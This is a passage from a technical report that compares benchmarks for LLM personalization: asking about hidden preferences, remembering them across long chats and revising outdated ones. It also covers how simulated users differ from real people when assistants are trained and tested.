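At turn 1 the two inputs are identical, so B(1) is zero apart from random variation. A general improvement in style raises both scores, so it largely cancels out in B. Suppose an untrained model scores 3.7 at turn 10 with the conversation and 3.6 without it, and a trained one scores 4.6 and 4.3. Training has raised the score with the conversation by 0.9 points, but B(10) only from 0.1 to 0.3. Better use of the conversation would account for 0.2 of the 0.9 points, and the other 0.7 would be an improvement that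 any user gets from the first message on. This control needs one extra reply and one extra score per turn, but no new conversations.

B(k) also counts ordinary continuity, such as remembering which leaves "the bottom ones" are. Scoring the same replies against another user's persona, like the control in *STaR-GATE*, would help separate continuity from personal fit.

Starting every conversation with "Hello" is also useful because it reveals any opening that the judge scores highly whichever model produces it. It works best together with B(k), because all models' scores rise once the user introduces a subject.

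A style baseline would test the simplest alternative explanation for the gains, which is that the trained model just writes short, warm, lively replies. Developers can instruct the untrained model to write this way and run the same test on it. If it matches the trained model, the training was unnecessary. Wu and colleagues' copies trained on rejected replies come close to such a baseline, but they also learned from how GPT-4o reads a message. Zhang, Li and colleagues similarly compare CORE with versions that have its intermediate format or its extra labels but can't update the stored profile, to test whether the format or labels alone explain the gains.

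The test can also score the model's inferences about the user separately from its replies. CORE's evaluation compares the model's profile with reference labels and uses the judge only for replies. One measure is the share of profile fields in which the model's most probable value is correct. Another, drift, is the probability the model gives to values other than the established one. If Maureen likes thorough explanations and the model gives that preference a probability of 0.8, drift for that field is 0.2. These measures cover the 91.4% of ALOE's attributes that fit into fixed fields. Zhang, Wang and colleagues likewise make the accuracy of inferred preferences their main result. An accurate profile doesn't guarantee a good reply, as RLPA's poor results with the profile reward alone showed. But if reply scores rise while the profile stays wrong, the model is raising them by some means other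 than learning the user's preferences.

The judge needs three changes. It should read the conversation so far, so that it can penalize replies that repeat questions or use facts the user never disclosed. It should score personal fit and general quality separately, so that brevity doesn't affect the score for fit. And it should receive a list of what the user wants from a reply to this message, written before the test by someone who has read the persona. For Maureen's first message, the list might ask for a light tone, an explanation of why the leaves turn yellow, and no lecture on plant care. The judge then doesn't have to infer her taste, but its scores depend on how well the list's writer guessed it.

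## Choosing benchmarks for asking, remembering and revising

You can't tell from a low ALOE score why a reply failed to suit the user. Suppose Maureen wanted two lines about her tomatoes and got a long explanation. The assistant may never have asked how much detail she wanted, or it may have asked and forgotten her answer. Or it may still be following her earlier preference for thorough explanations, although she has been hinting for weeks that she has no time to read. Each failure needs a different remedy, and several newer benchmarks test for them separately.

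### Asking for what the user hasn't said

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song et al., 2025) tests whether an assistant can find a user's hidden preferences by asking about them. GPT-4o plays a user who has a question and one to three hidden preferences, which it reveals only when the assistant asks something relevant. The assistant asks one question per turn, for at most ten turns. After each answer, it writes a full reply to the user's original question, outside the conversation. A judge model, also GPT-4o, checks whether that reply satisfies every hidden preference, and the conversation ends as soon as a reply does.

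In one case, a user who avoids spicy food wants restaurant tips for Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then about fine or casual dining, then about dietary restrictions, so it had the preference after three turns. Qwen2.5-7B followed up the user's first answer with questions about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until turn 5.

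The table gives the share of conversations that succeeded, averaged over four small assistants that are now long out of date (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B). The averages were calculated for this report from the published results. The stop turn is the turn at which a conversation succeeded, with failures counted as ten.

| | One preference | Two preferences | Three preferences |
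|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| Personal finance | 83% | 76% | 81% |
| Pet ownership | 86% | 76% | 69% |
| Travel and restaurants | 83% | 44% | 39% |
| Shopping | 62% | 42% | 32% |
| All topics | 82% | 67% | 62% |
| Average stop turn | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Satisfying several preferences is harder than satisfying one, but no harder than expected if each preference were independent of the others. In that case, an assistant that satisfies any single preference 82% of the time would satisfy two 67% of the time and three 55% of the time. The stop turn rises largely because more conversations fail. Without the failures, it averages about 2.8 turns for one preference, 3.8 for two and 3.9 for three. The topic matters more than the number of preferences, since the assistants did better with three preferences in medical care than with one in shopping. Each topic has only ten users,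 though, so small differences between assistants mean little.

The scoring probably overstates how well the assistants do, because they get up to ten attempts at a reply. If the judge wrongly passed one unsuitable reply in 20, an assistant that learned nothing would still succeed in about 40% of its conversations. Tsaknakis and colleagues had three Claude models check the judge and found that GPT-4o followed its instructions in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini, so many false passes are still possible. Scoring a reply written before the first question would show how often an assistant succeeds without asking anything.

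A related task, summarizing a text to the user's taste, helps separate how well an assistant asks about preferences from how well it uses the answers. When the simulated user could also comment on a draft, the average success rate of two assistants rose from 73% to 95%, so they could evidently satisfy most preferences once the user pointed them out. However, Tsaknakis and colleagues found that the most frequent errors in question answering were ignoring a preference the assistant had already discovered and applying one only partly. A user who comments on every draft can correct such errors, which may be why they reduced success less in summarization.

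### Whether asking improves the answer

Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, compare replies with and without questions. They took problems from ten existing benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and assigned each problem to ten personas who want the answer explained in different ways. For each pair of persona and problem, a profile lists the attributes that matter, such as jargon or empathy. Attribute j has a desired value vⱼ and a weight wⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. A judge model rates reply r on each attribute, with 5 as the best rating, and the overall score is

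PrefAlign(r) = Σⱼ wⱼ · gⱼ(r, vⱼ)

where gⱼ is the rating for attribute j. Every model writes a reply with only the problem (the baseline), another after up to five turns with the simulated user (discovery), and a third with the full profile (the oracle condition). The benchmark then reports how much of the possible improvement the model achieved by asking:

100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

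A model that scores 3.0 without questions, 3.2 after asking and 4.0 with the full profile gets 20. If its reply gets worse after asking, the result is negative.

Li, Bose and colleagues tested 21 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Of the 210 combinations of model and task, 61 had negative scores. The abstract describes this as 29% of personalization attempts, but each score summarizes 1,000 scenarios, so the share of individual conversations that got worse could be quite different. The highest score for any model on any task was 40. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4 averaged 16 over the ten tasks, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 23. A small gap between the baseline and the oracle condition magnifies any difference, so extreme scores need some caution. This may have contributed to o3's score of −50 on a set of logic problems.

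The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.445), which Li, Bose and colleagues take as evidence that good personalization needs more questions. But when they made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions in a follow-up experiment, asking more questions improved the replies in social reasoning and made them worse in mathematics and science.

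PrefDisco also tests whether personalized answers are still correct. Accuracy was 65.2% without personalization, 61.8% when the model had the full profile and 60.1% when it had to ask the user questions. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to satisfy the preferences, not from the conversation. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the loss was 12.1%, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose by 5.4%. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that reinforcement learning on mathematics makes models rely on a few ways of solving a problem, so the models make mistakes when a user needs a different one.

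The weakest part of the benchmark is that a language model chose which attributes matter to a user. In a check, its choices agreed with the majority vote of three annotators 61.5% of the time. Half of the attributes in the check were supposed to be relevant, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. A model being tested could therefore lose points for not asking about something that few people in the persona's position would care about.

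### Remembering a preference through other talk

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a user's preference and a later question to which it is relevant. For example, a user tells an assistant that they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by choosing among options, or mentions it in passing during a longer conversation. Up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat, taken from real conversations with language models, separate the preference from the question.

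A generic reply to any of the questions would probably violate the preference, so a model that ignores what the user said should score close to zero. Claude 3 Sonnet checks whether each reply violates the preference, acknowledges it, invents a different one, and helps the user. To pass, a reply must be helpful and respect the preference. Zhao, Hong and colleagues checked 200 judgments by hand and found errors in 5%.

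The table shows the share of replies that passed for three 2024 models on questions about restaurants while travelling. The reminder is one sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference.

| | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
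| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The scores are out of date, but comparing replies with and without a reminder is still a good way to diagnose a failure. At ten turns, Gemini could find the preference in its context but didn't apply it until reminded. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped, so Gemini could probably no longer find the preference. Such a model needs better retrieval, for example a search that puts the most relevant earlier messages back into the prompt. This method gave the best results for most of the models Zhao, Hong and colleagues tested it on.

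They also used SFT to train the habit into Mistral 7B. The model first wrote replies with the reminder in its prompt, then was trained to produce the same replies without it, after up to ten turns of unrelated talk. The trained model beat every prompting method on topics it hadn't trained on, and training on longer conversations helped it at lengths of up to 70 turns.

#### Preferences that users only imply

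A model can pass PrefEval's easiest questions by finding one plain sentence. RealPref, the benchmark in Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), *Towards Natural Personalization*, varies how openly the user speaks. It has 100 invented users with ten preferences each, and every preference appears in four forms:

- **Direct statement.** The user says what they prefer in one message.
- **Mention in context.** The preference comes up in a conversation about something else.
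- **Style.** The user implies it through a metaphor, a contrast or a rhetorical question. For example, someone who loves dance classes wonders how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day.
- **Experience.** The preference emerges over several sessions. The user is willing to try the gym, later reports that they can't stick to it, and finally says that a group dance class feels great.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 rated open-ended replies from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. Scores fell as the preferences became less explicit and as the histories got longer, most clearly for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The drop may have been less clear for the other models because they seldom used the preferences in open-ended replies at all. When the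 total length was held at 142,000 tokens, replies were worse if more of the unrelated talk came right before the question. All results come from a single run.

The awareness rating is based on the assumption that a model that uses a preference will mention it. An assistant that suggests a dance class without mentioning the user's preference would lose points, although ALOE's preferred replies were supposed to use preferences this way. Developers who want unobtrusive personalization should give more weight to the alignment score.

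Guo and colleagues also compared question formats. Multiple-choice scores were high and differed little between models. The researchers suspect that models can often find the answer by elimination. For example, if the user dislikes the gym, the three wrong options may all involve going there, which leaves only the right answer. When models saw a single option and had to judge whether it suited the user, scores fell closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Open-ended replies showed the clearest differences between models.

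In another test, each user has three preferences that never appear in the history but can be inferred from others that do. One user dislikes routine and mainstream choices in food, beauty and travel, and is labeled as preferring independent films to blockbusters. Models did worse on these inferred preferences, though a reminder helped. The labels are also less certain, because GPT-4.1 inferred them and no user confirmed them. Someone with adventurous taste in food may well enjoy blockbusters, so with a real person the best reply might be to ask about films.

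#### How other tests of memory compare

PersonaMem, a benchmark from 2025, covers users whose profiles change over several sessions. According to Guo and colleagues, it leaves out implicit preferences. Its generation task checks which of four candidate replies the model assigns the highest probability, so it can't be used with commercial models that don't reveal these probabilities. As Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, HorizonBench (2026) records when a preference changed, but not whether the assistant should act on what it remembers, offer alternatives or check with the user.

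| | What the model has to do | How the reply is scored |
|---|---|---|
| PrefEval | Apply one preference after unrelated talk | Pass or fail, or a choice of four |
| RealPref | Apply preferences that users state or imply | Ratings from 1 to 5, a choice of four, or true or false |
| PersonaMem | Follow a profile that changes between sessions | Most probable of four given replies |
| HorizonBench | Track preferences that change over time | Against a record of each change |
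| Dey and colleagues | Decide how far to trust a remembered preference | Suitability of the strategy, as a choice of four or in a free reply |

PrefEval includes a small test in which the user states one preference and later a conflicting one. Claude 3 Sonnet followed the later preference more often than it did when the user stated only that preference. Zhao, Hong and colleagues suggest that repeated talk of preferences draws the model's attention to them. The user in this test states the new preference outright, whereas Dey and colleagues focus on the period before that, when the user has at most hinted at a change.

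### Revising a preference that may no longer hold

Dey and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Southern California, distinguish three states of a preference. A preference is *established* when the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, *uncertain* when the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, and *revised* when the user's taste has changed but they haven't yet stated the new preference. Once they state it, the preference counts as established again.

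They also define five strategies. An assistant can *exploit* a preference by acting on it, *elicit* missing information, *confirm* that a preference still holds, *hedge* by offering options, or *recalibrate* by acknowledging that a preference has changed and no longer relying on the old one.

One invented user, Beverley, normally books three-star hotels. When she plans a cricket weekend, the assistant should suggest three-star hotels without asking. In the next session, she is organizing a reunion and says she might spend more but hasn't decided, so the assistant should ask about her budget before listing hotels. By the following session, the benchmark's plan has changed her preference to four stars, so a budget based on three-star prices would be out of date.

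#### How people chose the right strategies

The benchmark's labels come from a study with 15 annotators, three for each of its five languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian). They read 500 dialogues, with three annotators per dialogue, and chose between replies that used different strategies. The table shows how often they preferred each strategy.

| State of the preference | Exploit | Elicit | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
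|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

Dey and colleagues used these choices to sort the strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Five strategies can be split into two groups in 15 ways. For each split, they measured how far the counts within a group differed from that group's average:

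Σᵢ (oᵢ − m)² / m

Here oᵢ is how often people chose strategy i, and m is the average count in its group. The chosen split has the smallest total. For established preferences, only exploiting is acceptable. For uncertain ones, eliciting, confirming and hedging are acceptable, and for revised ones, recalibrating is acceptable too.

When a preference had changed, few annotators wanted the assistant to act on the old one, and the rest were almost evenly divided among the four alternatives. The benchmark can therefore show whether an assistant still acts on old preferences, but not which alternative is the best way to handle a change.

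#### Building the conversations

The full benchmark has 250 personas and 25,006 scored turns. Before any conversation starts, a language model writes a plan for 10 to 14 sessions, including when a preference will change and how openly the user will show it. A second model plays the user. Three judge models then label what each message reveals, without seeing the current values of the user's preferences. Combining their labels with the plan gives the state of the preference at each turn.

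This method gives exact labels, but a preference can change in the plan before the user has made the change clear. In the session where Beverley's preference counts as revised, her message only asks for a checklist and a timeline. Her only hint, one session earlier, was that she hadn't decided, so it is a partly understandable mistake for a model to keep to three stars. Still, the human annotators picked an acceptable reply from four options 92% of the time, so the conversations usually contain enough evidence to choose between given replies.

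#### Choosing a good reply and writing one

Dey and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, a model picked one of four replies, two of which used acceptable strategies. In the open-ended test, the model wrote its own reply, and judge models identified the reply's main strategy. The table gives the average results and, separately, those of GPT-5.4, the best of the eight.

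| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked an acceptable reply | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Wrote an acceptable reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Wrote an acceptable reply, GPT-5.4 only | 90% | 62% | 68% |
| Wrote a reply that mainly acted on the old preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |
| Wrote an acceptable reply when told which strategy to use | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

The models mostly act on what they remember, regardless of its state. The last row shows that they can carry out the other strategies, so their difficulty is choosing one unprompted. The average success rate in the open-ended test was somewhat lower in Hindi and Indonesian than in the other languages.

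The gap between picking a good reply and writing one is smaller than it looks, because guessing scores 50% on the multiple-choice test. If a model recognizes a good reply in a fraction k of cases and guesses in the rest, its score is 0.5 + 0.5k. On that assumption, the models recognized a good reply in about 81% of established cases, 65% of uncertain ones and 67% of revised ones. The gap then disappears for established preferences, but 28 points remain for uncertain ones and 19 for revised ones.

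The scoring rule for open-ended replies also affects the scores. Suppose Beverley's assistant lists three-star hotels and ends by asking whether she would like something better. The reply fails because it is mainly a list of those hotels. If one acceptable element were enough to pass, average scores would rise to 48.1% for uncertain preferences and 55.3% for revised ones, still far below the multiple-choice scores.

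A suitable strategy doesn't guarantee a satisfied user. When the user's preferences were uncertain, GPT-5.4 chose acceptable strategies more often than Opus 4.7 (62% against 45%), but the simulated user accepted fewer of its replies (52% against 66%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the user and may have favoured Opus 4.7, which is from the same model family. Some users may also prefer to get an immediate answer rather than be asked a careful question.

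#### Why better prompts hardly helped

Dey and colleagues tried five ways to improve the replies without training. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable replies.

| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the strategies and when to use them | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| A summary with the true state of each preference | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
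| Instructions to reason step by step | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| Worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| The best of five replies | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Instructions, reasoning and examples made the models a little more cautious in all cases, even when the user had already been clear. Sampling five replies and keeping the best barely helped, although if each reply had an independent 37% chance of being acceptable, at least one of five would be acceptable 90% of the time. This suggests that a model's five replies nearly always use the same strategy.

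These results don't rule out every approach that avoids training. None of the five prompts gave the model both the true state of the preference and rules for what to do in that state. A developer could also have the model write one reply for each strategy and then choose among them. Models picked an acceptable reply in over 80% of cases in the multiple-choice test, so this might work much better than sampling five similar replies, though it would take several times as much computation.

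Dey and colleagues examined the activations of four open models to find out why the models ignore the state of a preference. A simple classifier identified the state from these activations 80.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Another predicted the strategy of the next reply 70.0% of the time. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the preference signal had no significant effect on the strategy. The models seem to encode that a preference has become doubtful without using this information to select a reply strategy.

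#### Training the missing connection

Dey and colleagues then trained the four open models with GRPO. The basic reward was the average of three scores, for the strategy, the quality of the reply and the simulated user's acceptance. They added a second reward for internally representing a suitable strategy:

r_Link = −KL( P(strategy | h) ‖ Pref(s) )

Here h is the model's activations over the first eight tokens of its reply, P is the classifier's estimate of the strategy the model is about to use, and Pref(s) is the distribution of human choices for state s, as in the table of annotators' preferences. Suppose a preference is uncertain, and the classifier gives exploiting a probability of 80% and each of the other strategies 5%. The reward is then about −1.5. It would be zero if the classifier's estimate matched the human distribution. This term has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward. Because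 the target is a distribution, the model can use any of the strategies people accepted.

| Average of four open models | Acceptable strategy | Reply accepted by the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0% | 36.3% |
| GRPO with the basic reward | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| GRPO with the added reward | 65.5% | 48.0% |

The added reward also helped the models with new personas. With the basic reward, the share of acceptable strategies was 11.5 points lower on the benchmark than on conversations like those in training. The added reward reduced this gap to 6.5 points. A further version, which also rewarded the model for changing strategy when the researchers altered its internal representation of the state, did about as well.

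Training therefore worked far better than prompting, but the simulated user still rejected about half of the replies. The averages combine the three states, so they don't show whether the models became too hesitant about established preferences. The method requires access to a model's activations. Like CORE, it also requires labels that records of real conversations lack.

### Which test supports which claim

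| Claim about a model | Test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| It finds hidden preferences by asking | Latent-preference benchmark of Tsaknakis and colleagues | Success before the first question and after each answer |
| Its questions improve the reply without making it less accurate | PrefDisco | Fit and accuracy with no information, after questions, and with the full profile |
| It applies a stated preference much later | PrefEval | Open-ended replies with and without a reminder |
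| It understands preferences that users only imply | RealPref | Alignment scores for each of the four forms |
| It stops relying on doubtful or outdated preferences | Benchmark of Dey and colleagues | Open-ended replies, separately for each state |
| It adapts to a user during a friendly chat | ALOE | The benefit of having the conversation, not only the rise in scores |

Every comparison should include an untrained version of the model and a version with a simple prompt, since a one-sentence prompt fixed many failures on PrefEval. Developers who test changed preferences should also report results for established ones, because a model that questions everything would look good if only the uncertain and revised turns were scored.

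A model trained to ask questions should be tested on more than one of these benchmarks. The benchmark by Dey and colleagues records whether a model asks, but the conversation always continues from a prewritten reply, so the user never answers the model's question. PrefEval supplies the preference, so the model doesn't need to ask. To test whether a model learns a preference and keeps using it, a developer could let the model question a simulated user, insert PrefEval's unrelated conversation, and then ask a question for which a generic reply would violate what the user said.

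## Replacing simulated users with real ones

Most of the training and testing described so far relies on a language model that plays the user. These simulated users usually answer an assistant's questions quickly, politely and truthfully. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce, but several have appeared since.

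### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench. In this test, a customer asks an agent for help with tasks such as changing a flight booking or returning a purchase. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on a maths problem or a document with an assistant, then had GPT-4o play the same users. *AutoSim* (2026) compares real and simulated users of a conversational search system.

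| | People | Prompted model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, maths tutoring | 15.5 | 89.5 | Dou and colleagues |
| Words per message, writing a document | 32.6 | 123.9 | Dou and colleagues |
| Words per message, search | 12.8 | 37.5 | *AutoSim* |
| Short turns, customer service | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
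| Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

Simulated users also give more information at once than real ones. A real customer might open with a first name and the word "return", while a simulated one gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When the agent makes a mistake, real customers complain or accuse it, whereas simulated customers tend to suggest something else to try.

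Simulated users can also be too willing to answer. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o in the role of a user asking a multiple-choice question. When the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, GPT-4o supplied one 61% of the time, though someone who really needed to know wouldn't have one to give. When the assistant suggested a different activity instead, GPT-4o dropped its original question in 29% of cases.

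Real users also vary more than simulated ones. Dou and colleagues found that when two people worked on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

To summarize such differences, Zhou and colleagues compare the rate of each behaviour among simulated users (M) with the rate among people (H):

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

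A simulator scores 100 on a behaviour if it shows that behaviour at the same rate as real users. For politeness, GPT-4o gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages these scores within four kinds of behaviour, then combines the averages with two measures of how well the agent's success rate and the users' ratings match between simulated and real users. Separate groups of people score 92.7 against one another on this index, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Because the formula compares group averages, a simulator could score well without producing the differences between individuals that personalization depends on.

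The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Better instructions didn't easily fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of the model's habits became more like theirs, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated and real users can give similar average success rates even when the results differ widely on particular tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks, three for each of six success rates from 0 to 100% with simulated users, so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the success rate was 31% on tasks that always failed in simulation and only 39% on those that succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this mismatch probably arose because they used the same five simulated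 runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rates, so some tasks scored 0% by chance and would have done better in a repeat.

The study's comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, since everyone drew from the same tasks. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. Success rates with simulated users also differed more from those with AAVE speakers, by an average of 20 points, compared with 12 for Standard American English speakers. An assistant tuned on simulated users could therefore seem ready while still failing particular groups.

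Participants in both customer-service studies acted out goals they were given, so the results may not reflect how people talk about their own tastes. Participants in *SimulatorArena* chose their own problems and topics, which is closer to ordinary use.

### Models trained to imitate users

A chat model makes an odd user because its training rewarded it for being a helpful assistant. Naous and colleagues instead trained UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation. They started from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarize what each user wanted in general terms. They then used ordinary SFT to teach the model to write each user message from this summary and the conversation so far. A conversation with K user messages supplies K + 1 examples, because the model also learns to produce an end marker where the person stopped writing. The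 training set had 343,951 conversations.

UserLM-8b predicted where real conversations ended with an F1 score of 63.5, compared with 1.4 for GPT-4o, which almost never stopped at the right point. It gave away the answer to its own multiple-choice question in only 6% of cases. An AI-text detector rated UserLM-8b's messages 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's.

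When UserLM-8b played the user in coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. But no people attempted those tasks in the experiment, and a confused simulated user would also lower the score.

Zhou and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It also gave 4.8 order numbers and similar identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. Three other models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models than with real customers, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following complex instructions.

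The two sets of results are compatible because UserLM-8b was trained on brief summaries of goals, while a τ-bench customer has to convey exact details and constraints. A developer who uses a model like UserLM-8b to test personalization should check both that it sounds like a person and that it keeps to the preferences in its persona.

### Whether simulated users rank assistants as people do

A simulated user that doesn't write like a person could still identify the better assistant. Dou and colleagues tested this with nine assistants. They had a judge model rate each simulated conversation, then compared its ratings with those people gave after their own conversations. They averaged each assistant's ratings separately for three difficulty levels in the maths task and three document types in the document task, which gave 27 averages per task.

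When GPT-4o was prompted to reason before writing the user's message, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. For tutoring, the most useful profile described how the person interacted, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. For documents, the most useful profile also covered the person's knowledge, preferences and writing style. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about ten cents, compared with five or six dollars for one with a person.

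These correlations are good enough for sorting strong assistants from weak ones, but they are imprecise. With 27 averages, a measured correlation of 0.77 means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.89. GPT-4o also extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulated user was meant to reproduce, and a developer testing a new assistant on new users won't have that conversation. The correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that a simulated Maureen would choose the same assistant as the real one.

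Ranking agents is also easier than judging how satisfied people are with them. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the human customers. It overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and the agent overall by 18%. If it overrated every agent equally, their order would stay the same, but its ratings would still overstate how satisfied users are. The automatic check of whether the database ended in the right state was no substitute for asking people either, since customers considered 71% of the failing conversations successful and a third of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

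ALOE's human check doesn't settle this issue for personalization, since its annotators rated replies to invented people.

### What an obliging user teaches an assistant

Suppose an assistant has learned to ask gardeners "Quick tip or full explanation?" In the earlier example, that question raised the expected score from 0.62 to 0.80, a gain of 0.18, if everyone answered correctly. If 20% of gardeners ignore the question and receive the compost tip they would have received anyway, the gain drops to 0.14. If 20% instead give an answer that doesn't match what they want, and the assistant believes them, the gain drops to 0.09, and it reaches zero when 42% of answers are wrong.

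With a penalty of 0.10 per question, the assistant should ask the gardeners who answer truthfully but not those who are wrong a fifth of the time. An assistant trained only with truthful users would ask both groups, because every answer in its training was true. It would also have had no practice responding when someone writes "whatever" or changes the subject.

Suh and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. Besides their user study, they paired each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. The table gives the judge's average scores out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a column, because more cooperative users lead to higher scores.

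| Assistant's training | Tested with the role-playing user | Tested with the user fine-tuned on WildChat | Tested with a second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| With the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| With a role-playing user given a persona | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| With the user fine-tuned on WildChat | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All three kinds of training look equally good in the first column, but the other columns show a gap of about ten points between the plain role-playing user and the fine-tuned one. Personas close most of this gap with the first fine-tuned user but less than half of it with the second, whose training data came from a later period.

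Testing an assistant with a simulator it wasn't trained with can therefore reveal problems with little effort, but it doesn't replace testing with people. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing user still gained about 12 points over the untrained one with the fine-tuned users, but real participants preferred it only half the time.

When Suh and colleagues replaced the 14-billion-parameter model role-playing the persona version of the user with a newer 32-billion-parameter model, the resulting assistant was not significantly better. But enlarging the fine-tuned user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 68% to 75% on requests from held-out WildChat conversations. Greater capacity seems to help a model imitate people only if it has examples of how they behave.

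These experiments don't establish that the failed assistant asked too many questions. Participants praised its complete drafts and tidy structure, but often found that it was stiff and overused bullet points. The assistants were also small, with 3 billion parameters. Excessive asking is still a plausible risk, though its effect hasn't been measured. The human studies of assistants trained to ask questions don't rule it out, because CollabLLM's participants had prepared notes to share and people in the 76-person picture study had the answers in front of them.

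As a precaution, developers could train the assistant with simulated users who sometimes skip a question, answer vaguely or contradict themselves, at rates estimated from real conversations. They could then plot reply quality against the share of unhelpful answers and check whether the assistant asks fewer questions as that share rises.

### Reading preferences from real conversations

Real conversations can also supply the preferences themselves. Sources differ in how directly the person expresses a preference and how much a language model has to fill in.

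#### Ratings by the person who had the conversation

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links participants' survey answers about their preferences to their ratings of their own conversations with language models. It covers 1,500 people and 8,011 conversations, or about five per person. Unlike ALOE's labels, PRISM's come from the people they describe. Developers can also compare what people say they want with what they rate highly.

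The dataset is also useful for checking simulated users. Naous and colleagues measured how well UserLM-8b, which was trained on other conversations, predicted the user messages in PRISM. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, was 7.4, against 20.8 for the best chat model in that comparison. But PRISM's participants joined a study and rated replies because the study required it. The dataset therefore leaves out people who would never sign up, and five conversations per person are not many for learning how someone's preferences change.

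#### Complaints turned into preference pairs

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted preferences from existing conversations without asking users for them. They searched 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the reply. GPT-4 classified these signs using nine criteria for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between humans.

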